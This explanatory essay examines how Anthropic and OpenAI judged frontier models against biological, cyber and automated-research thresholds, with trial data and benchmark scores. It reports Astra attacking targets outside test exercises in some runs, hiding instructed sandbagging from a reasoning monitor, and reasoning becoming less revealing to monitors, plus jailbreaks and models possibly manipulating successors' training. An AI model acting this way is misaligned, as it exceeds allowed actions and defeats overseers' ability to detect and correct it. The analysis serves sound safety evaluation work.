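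Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, though it still made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for stronger protection, so in May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. It never established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it left Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

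The ASL-3 safeguards include filters that scan questions and answers in real time and block dangerous material. Anthropic vets people who need exemptions, such as researchers at life sciences companies. It also pays up to $45,000 to anyone who finds a new way to bypass the filters that works across many questions. It protects the model's weights against most thieves, but not against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers.

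OpenAI took a similar step two months later, in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the corresponding safeguards anyway.

Such precautions help only if they are running. Mowshowitz points to a mistake that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. For almost a year, the biological filters did not cover some of the traffic from outside firms that supplied human feedback on its models, because that traffic was labeled for internal use. The gap involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's main worry was that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere, which seems right given how large the gap was and how long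 it lasted.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI help carries over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and 76 to use the internet without them. The investigators did not know who was in which group.

The trial's main measure was whether a person completed the core series of tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial could not rule out that AI nearly doubles a beginner's chance of finishing.

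The other results slightly favoured AI. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true figure under the model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps. The estimated probability that AI helped with this was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

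The models of mid-2025 probably gave beginners a modest amount of help, much less than the written tests suggested. Mowshowitz is not very worried by a roughly 1.4-fold uplift, because he expects AI to speed up nearly all mental work to some extent. He would be more alarmed by a tenfold gain, or by help that let people do something they previously had no reasonable way of doing.

A real attacker would have to work in secret and without the trial's ready-made laboratory, but might practise for years and could use a newer model.

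### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic says these results leave it in a "zone of ambiguity" because its models do too well on the quick tests for it to argue that the risk is low, but those tests do not prove that the risk is high.

Anthropic's February evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 was mixed. The model scored 60% on a set of questions about creatively engineering harmless organisms, while people with PhDs scored 14%. Anthropic also cites a trial in which PhD-level experts used a model to write a plan for reconstructing a difficult virus. The plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic regarded an average of 1.8 or more as enough to rule out the more serious level of danger.

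Anthropic gives several reasons for its uncertainty. It doesn't know who the attackers would be or how skilled they would be. Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people mostly learn by doing. Testers also have to use safe substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

Long trials also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview followed in April. The trial therefore provides good evidence about the models people used in summer 2025, but that evidence is much weaker when applied to current models.

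Anthropic's approach to testing adds to the gap. Since releasing Opus 4, it has required ASL-3 safeguards for any model of similar or greater general ability. It reserves its expensive uplift trials in this area for weaker models, to see whether they can do without those safeguards. Its February report on Opus 4.6 therefore relied on trial results from Opus 4 for the lower threshold. This makes sense for deciding which models need safeguards, since strong models get them regardless of trial results. But it also leaves outsiders with less information about the most capable models, which are the most important ones to understand.

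Even the quick tests can mislead about which model is stronger. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below Anthropic's threshold of 0.80, while the older Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that graders gave credit for, and Anthropic did not think it was less capable than the older model.

### How close did Mythos 5 come?

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but found the higher one much harder to judge. In June it concluded that the model was below the higher threshold but close to it.

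The company was most worried by the results of an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than any of the specialist teams. Independent experts estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

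Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, which is close to what the threshold describes. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if specialist knowledge made no difference. Anthropic also doesn't describe any teams that worked without the model, so readers can't tell how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The result makes a large specialist advantage seem less likely but supports few other conclusions.

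Biologists and chemists who questioned Mythos 5 called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have hired a specialist to do. They also found serious weaknesses. It rarely came up with ideas they considered new, its first plans were too optimistic, and it sometimes noticed a flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. In a separate trial, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic attack, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

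Anthropic gave most weight to the model's lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. It added that AI usually performs worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes a lot of expertise. These are reasonable grounds for the verdict, but they may not last. Anthropic expects that better tools and prompting could fix some of the other faults, such as invented citations. It also could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so the experts may have judged them too harshly or too kindly.

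Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards. In February it had decided not to extend its filters to cover novel weapons, because doing so might interfere with valuable medical research. In June it added filters that restrict advanced biology in Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model, and planned to offer the full abilities to vetted users. It admitted that a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model without safeguards, for instance by stealing it. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic changed what counts as crossing the threshold, but says it is taking the underlying problem "deadly seriously". The safeguards matter more to the public than the change to the threshold, though the stricter reading of its rule would have obliged Anthropic to add them.

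### Anthropic's estimate of the risk

Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from novel weapons low but higher than for any previous model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic roughly estimated in its August report that each potential attacker had a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, that each attempt had a 1% to 10% chance of success, and that a finished weapon had a 5% to 20% chance of being used within a decade.

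Multiplying the low figures gives a chance of one in 200,000 for each attacker, and multiplying the high ones gives one in 500. With ten potential attackers, the chance over a decade would be between one in 20,000 and one in 50, which matches the overall figures Mowshowitz quotes. The high estimate is 400 times the low one.

Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance that a state would try if it expected to succeed and the chance that a finished weapon would escape by accident. A better model would change the chance of success, so an estimate made with this year's models may not hold for next year's. Even 2% a decade, or about 0.2% a year, is a high risk for a disaster on this scale. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so a 0.2% annual chance of the same damage would have an expected cost of about $32 billion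 a year in the United States alone.

### The verdicts since June

Anthropic's verdicts on the several models it has released since then have hardly changed. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. On 1 September, it reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty" about Claude Mythos 5.1, and gave the public version the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It treated Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, as reaching the lower threshold.

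MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an external review, concluded that Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 depended mainly on evaluations by human experts. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for the higher threshold that Anthropic had introduced since May. Experts can probably assess a quality such as scientific judgement better than automated tests can, but their evaluations are slow and expensive, and a different panel might reach a different view.

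In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher threshold. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it offers the model to vetted organisations in biomedical research and gives everyone else Fable 5.2, the same model with strong safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the verdict but doubted that tests like these would predict a sudden jump in ability.

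That doubt is well founded, because some of the verdicts depend on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic placed Opus 4.8 below the higher threshold largely because the model was weaker than Mythos Preview, and ran only automated tests on it. Such comparisons work well when each model is slightly better or worse than the last, but they would work badly if a model suddenly became able to produce original ideas in biology, as Mythos Preview suddenly became able to exploit flaws in Firefox.

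### Hands-on skill or outdated tests?

People who think hands-on skill is still the main barrier can cite the low completion rate in the laboratory trial and the critical failures in many of the plans. Others think the tests are out of date, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and experts now describe kinds of help they did not get from earlier models. Both sides are right about the evidence they cite, but much of it concerns different kinds of attackers.

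The argument from hands-on skill is fairly strong for beginners. More than nine in ten of Hong and colleagues' participants failed to finish, with or without AI, even though someone else had equipped the laboratory. But AI could still raise a beginner's chance of success by helping with the planning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 20% chance of making a sound plan and a 2% chance of carrying it out. If AI raises the first figure to 80% and doesn't change the second, the overall chance rises from 0.4% to 1.6%, which is still small but four times as high. AI's help would be irrelevant only if the beginner had practically no chance of succeeding in the laboratory.

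The argument is much weaker for the teams covered by the higher threshold. A group with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs already has people who can do laboratory work. But it may lack a specialist's knowledge of one problem, and Mowshowitz points out that a single exchange with a model might supply it. Even a well-run trial with beginners cannot show how much such a team would gain.

Forecasters have also tried to estimate the risk, but they too have little evidence about current models. Repeating the same laboratory trial with each new generation of models would be more useful, with enough participants to detect a doubling and some who have experience. Each result would still be out of date by the time it was published, but a series of them would show whether the gap between written tests and laboratory work was closing.

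Until then, companies have to choose safeguards without knowing how much danger they prevent. The filters can also block vaccine researchers, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. In February, Anthropic was unsure whether any way of making the risk from novel weapons very low would justify the harm to medical research. Vetted access reduces that harm for scientists at large institutions, but a student or a small laboratory abroad may find it harder to qualify.

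## How did OpenAI decide that a model had reached its critical cyber threshold?

In hacking, unlike biology, testers can give a model a real target and see whether it breaks in. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI used evidence of this kind to rate a new model, Astra, as Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. Two days later, OpenAI released it to the public but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

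### What the wording leaves open

The threshold mainly concerns zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. A model is Critical if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that a model able to break into all software would let a single actor cause a catastrophe, for instance by hacking military or industrial systems.

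Several of these terms are open to interpretation. "Many" does not specify a number, and one browser on a billion computers may matter more than 50 obscure programs. "Hardened" means that engineers have added protections that make flaws difficult to exploit, but nearly all up-to-date software has some, and a bank's servers have more than a home laptop. "Critical systems" clearly includes the controls of a power station but may not include a web browser. "Without human intervention" might rule out only expert advice, or any instruction after the first.

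The line between Critical and High, the level below, is also unclear. Before it had treated any model as High in cybersecurity, OpenAI explained in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that the level included models able to develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". On that reading, a High model can already do much of what the first Critical condition describes. A Critical model differs mainly in how many systems it can break and how little help it needs, and the wording is least precise on these two points.

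*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and says that Critical "sounds extremely high". It also raises the concern that models might massively boost human hackers before they automate the work. The Critical definition does leave this gap, because a model that made a skilled team ten times faster could stay below the threshold as long as the team still had to steer it.

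### Seven months from High to Critical

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| February | A model is High in cybersecurity for the first time | Safeguards against misuse, which OpenAI strengthened at each later launch |
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | A pause for Astra work that fell short of new security rules; monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent |
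| 1 September | Astra "meets" the threshold | A plan to release Astra but reserve advanced hacking work for a few testers |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra as a Critical model | Monitoring for unauthorised actions extends to most outside use |
| 22 September | Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, are High | The safeguards from the previous generation, GPT-5.6 |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its August judgement the night before, after a few days of testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. The assessment still had practical effects, because the framework requires extra safeguards during development even for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will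 reach Critical.

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt until the company has specified safeguards for Critical models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that failed the new security rules. It is hard to judge whether that satisfied the framework, because OpenAI's August announcements describe individual controls, such as encrypting the model and isolating it from the internet, without setting out a general Critical standard.

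It is also hard to say how much delay the label caused, because the label and the Hugging Face break-in both pushed OpenAI towards the same precautions. The two-week training pause followed the break-in, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI says it held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the model unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Astra needed much longer than an hour to develop new exploits in OpenAI's tests, but a model that already had a working exploit could do a lot of damage within an hour.

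### A perfect score that settled little

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. The test uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, explains the scoring. For each flaw, the model gets five attempts and can pass up to 16 checkpoints on the way to full control of the target program. If any attempt gains full control, the model earns full marks for that flaw. Otherwise, its score is the share of checkpoints it passed. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws.

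This method measures a model's best performance, which is relevant when an attacker can keep trying. It is a weaker measure of reliability, because a model that gained full control in only half of its attempts would still be expected to earn full marks on about 97% of the flaws.

OpenAI also suspected that Astra had learned about some of the software flaws during training, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw in the same software and exploited that instead. Either flaw would serve an attacker, but a model can do well on a test of old flaws by remembering them, and the Critical threshold concerns flaws that nobody has published.

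OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time. The fall from 100% probably exaggerates the effect of contamination, because OpenAI appears to have counted only full control this time, with no partial credit and no best-of-five scoring. During this test Astra also found and used two zero-days, which bear more directly on the threshold than the 100% score does. OpenAI reported both to the software's maintainers.

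GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI kept at High, is a useful comparison. The ExploitGym result for Astra comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and the other figures from OpenAI.

| Test | Task | Astra (Critical) | GPT-6 Sol (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws | 100% | 81.7% |
| Newer internal version | Exploit 20 recently published flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% |
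| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in browser engines | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws, with no partial credit | 42.4% | 22.1% |
| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws in 22 programs like those OpenAI uses internally | 45.5% | 4.5% |

Astra and GPT-6 Sol have fairly similar scores on ExploitBench, the older benchmark. But Astra does almost six times as well on the recent flaws, and it broke ten targets on Sandbox Bench while GPT-6 Sol broke one. With ExploitBench alone, OpenAI would have had trouble explaining why the two models belong on different levels.

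Under OpenAI's framework, automated tests come with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a given capability level. The system card lists these scores for biology, including 31% on a virology test, but not for the cyber tests. Readers therefore cannot tell how much lower Astra could have scored and still been rated Critical. The missing thresholds would matter a great deal for a model halfway between Astra and GPT-6 Sol, though they hardly matter for these two because the gap between them is so wide.

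### The expert-led tests

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts had Astra work on widely used software. They gave it a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

One target was a browser, and after 29 hours Astra had a working exploit that escaped its protective isolation. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The other target was the core of a hardened operating system. Astra found several previously unknown flaws there and within 12 hours had used one to gain full privileges from an ordinary user's account.

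These results fit most of the first condition well. Both targets had strong protections, and Astra did the research itself. The request to adapt the browser exploit contained no technical help, and an attacker whose exploit failed on the real browser would make the same request, though a strict reader might still count it as human intervention. Astra also had the source code, which attackers often lack. That advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because in a separate test Astra worked out 99.2% of 262 programs without their source code, given four tries at each.

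There is less evidence for "many". One browser and one operating system are not many, although the Sandbox Bench results add several more programs, and OpenAI says all but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days. OpenAI's public explanation is also looser than the framework. OpenAI says Astra can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which would still be true of a model that needed help with a few steps. The explanation follows the first condition, and OpenAI does not say in it whether Astra also meets the second.

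The expert tests seem to have mattered mainly for deciding that a model had reached the threshold. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI describes only automated tests, in which the model showed no clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a sensible use of experts' time if the automated tests are good enough to identify the next model that needs a closer look.

### What an outside tester found

Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra before release. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which supports the claim about "many" systems. Irregular also ran ten longer simulated attacks, which were closer to the second condition. Astra completed nine of them at least once and succeeded in 59% of its attempts overall.

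But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra broke a hardened browser and operating system, but OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". The test conditions also differed, since OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access while Irregular kept it off the public internet. The designation still stands because OpenAI's experts had confirmed successes, but Irregular's result suggests that Astra could not yet break into every target.

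Outsiders cannot resolve the difference, because OpenAI has withheld the names and configurations of its targets to protect people who have not yet installed the fixes. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means the company that made the decision also controls the most important evidence. In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. Irregular is the only outside tester whose results appear in the system card's section on cyber capabilities.

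OpenAI concluded that its model had reached the critical threshold without waiting for a perfect match with its own wording. This is some evidence of good faith, because the usual worry is that a company judging itself will understate the danger, and OpenAI reached the more burdensome conclusion. However, calling a model uniquely powerful can also be good advertising. OpenAI had a stronger conflict of interest when it next decided whether the safeguards were good enough to sell access.

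### Why a Critical model could go on sale

Under its framework, OpenAI can release a model labeled Critical only if it concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It had to consider both that criminals might use Astra to attack others and that Astra might attack something without permission.

To make Astra harder for criminals to misuse, OpenAI trained it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hostile cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters outside the model. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

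Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit with ordinary access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. A criminal who took over a vetted user's account could therefore get far more help from Astra with writing exploits. OpenAI includes this risk in its threat model and requires individual members to use stronger account security.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems. The company also warned that its monitors might interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

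The evidence about Astra's own conduct is mixed. OpenAI gave it extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut that required attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from simulated exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility, so the institute could not tell how it would behave with real ones.

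One of OpenAI's main safeguards, monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, also works less well on Astra than on its predecessor. *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely to reveal such signs in its reasoning. This may not matter much for hacking, because a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack that OpenAI had told Astra to make on the planted systems.

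When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a set of questions about dangerous subjects and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra did this only when instructed, but a future model that did it unprompted could stay classified as High when it should be Critical.

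In deciding to release Astra, OpenAI therefore had to weigh strong refusals and access limits against weaker monitoring, and its framework gives no figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable. The critic of the 2025 version had already complained that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse, even at High. The same critic thought misuse was fairly low-stakes for models that stay on a company's servers, because the company would probably notice small attacks first and could withdraw the model. That argument is reasonable for ordinary criminals but weaker for an attack that spreads by itself across a widely used system, one of the scenarios OpenAI considered, because withdrawing the model would not stop an attack already under way.

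OpenAI published a summary of its report on safeguards but kept the full version internal. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began in November, in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot gives outsiders a better view of the safeguards, but it started more than ten weeks after Astra went on sale.

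### Would another company have called it Critical?

Anthropic could not give Mythos Preview a matching label because its scaling policy has no threshold for hacking, but it held the model back anyway. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had also found that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. The two companies took similar precautions, but only OpenAI had a written rule that called for them.

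Meta stops developing any model it rates Critical. But it rates the risk that remains after safeguards, so it might rate a well-protected model with Astra's abilities as only Moderate. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level, and it kept the label. A law against releasing Critical models would need to specify whose definition it used. It would also need shared tests, because the best-known results for Mythos Preview come from tests on Firefox, while Astra's come from tests on the engine inside Chrome.

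## Has AI sped up its own development enough to cross a threshold?

Companies treat the ability to speed up AI research as dangerous, even though it does no direct harm, because it could bring every other dangerous ability sooner and leave less time to prepare for each one. For example, the laboratory trial with 153 beginners ended six months before its results came out. If AI progress doubled in pace, six months would bring as much change as a year used to, and a trial like that would be even further out of date when its results came out.

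Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement, the extreme case, is not inevitable but might make people more likely to lose control of AI. In its scaling policy, Anthropic points out that models widely used inside an AI company could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. As models do more of the research, fewer people are in a position to notice such manipulation.

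Anthropic's threshold also covers research in energy, robotics and weapons development. For now the company tests only for AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess.

### From one junior job to the pace of progress

Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 and has redefined it several times since.

| Version | What would cross the threshold | Why Anthropic made the change |
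|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development | AI might improve too fast for the company to evaluate the risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: doing all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Higher level: two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | To make clear which safeguards each level would need |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite of the policy |
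| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling the rate at which AI's overall abilities improve | Readers could have taken the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress, plausibly because of AI | To exclude cases in which AI merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere |

In 2025, Anthropic could rule out both levels by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By February 2026 it was struggling to rule out the entry-level threshold with confidence, and the rewrite two weeks later dropped it. This removed a test that had become too subjective, but it also meant that the threshold was now based on the work of the entire research staff rather than one junior job.

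The burden of proof also changed. Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. In version 3.4, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is.

The July 2026 change addressed cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage halves the progress that people could make alone, and AI help restores the earlier pace. AI has then doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the overall pace hasn't increased. Anthropic decided not to count this because the trend might simply continue instead of speeding up further. That makes sense if the worry is runaway improvement, but a company in that position would still depend on AI for half its progress, and the threshold would not reflect that dependence.

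Version 3.4 is also stricter than the 2025 wording because it must now be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The older measure was how fast the world's most capable model was improving, and it did not separate the effect of AI help from the effect of buying more chips.

### Why doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain

Anthropic explains the doubling with round numbers. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power to train their models, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each operation. Together these give a ninefold gain, equivalent to using nine times the computing power with the old methods. The gains multiply from year to year, so two normal years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress means making that gain in a single year. An 18-fold gain, though twice the size of a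 normal year's, is only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

The 2025 version used the same method with larger numbers. Anthropic estimated yearly gains of 4.2-fold from computing power, 2.8-fold from algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after the main training, which multiply to about 35-fold. Over two years, that compounds to about 1,200-fold, which the company rounded to 1,000.

Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less than this, because researchers supply only part of the progress. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and Anthropic's example illustrates it. If computing power still grows threefold, the remaining 27-fold gain has to come from algorithms. Algorithms normally improve threefold a year, so this would take three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

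Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so they cannot triple that progress just by thinking three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. In the standard economic formula, research speed then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times the labour.

| Researchers' productivity | Gain from computing power | Gain from algorithms | Total gain in a year | Rate of progress |
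|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Doubled | 3 | 4.7 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Nine times normal | 3 | 27 | 81 | 2 |

Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra therefore thinks Anthropic's researchers might now need to be about ten times as productive to keep progress at double the old rate, though the figure could be much higher or lower. Being ten times as productive is closer to each researcher having ten working days for every calendar day than to each having nine new colleagues, who would need briefing and would get in each other's way.

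Cotra notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. But calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

Counting code gives a different impression, because Anthropic's engineers now produce about eight times as much of it as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the testing organisation METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa's models all imply that coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. By the arithmetic in the table, doubling productivity would raise the rate of progress by only about a fifth.

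### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has twice reviewed what Anthropic's risk reports conclude about automated research. In May 2026 it reviewed the February report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through automated research. But it was unimpressed by the report's argument, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

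Many of the problems were in a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. The most serious fault was probably that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research greatly before fully automating it.

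Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was seeing signs of acceleration and had an unreleased model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. The company still judged that the pace had not doubled, but according to SiliconANGLE it was less confident of this than before.

Anthropic was even less confident in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of its report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

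METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's ninefold example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for an acceleration of exactly two, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish them. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR was right that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

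In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant as an early warning. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then. So the two organisations were fairly close on the facts, and disagreed more about how to describe models near the threshold. Under the 2025 rules, a plausible crossing would probably have been enough to trigger stronger safeguards.

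### METR's estimate

Alongside the review, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

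METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

| Calculation | Rate compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Months of earlier progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
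| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. The range across methods is more worrying, because its lower end shows hardly any acceleration. METR says the estimate may have dropped to 1.4 when it included other developers' models because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The choice between 1.9 and 1.4 also matters for the policy, which refers to "the pace of AI progress" without specifying whose.

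Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. A single jump would be much less alarming than a faster trend, because it need not happen again. Mowshowitz argues that this reading fails once unreleased internal models are included, which raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, outsiders cannot test those internal models.

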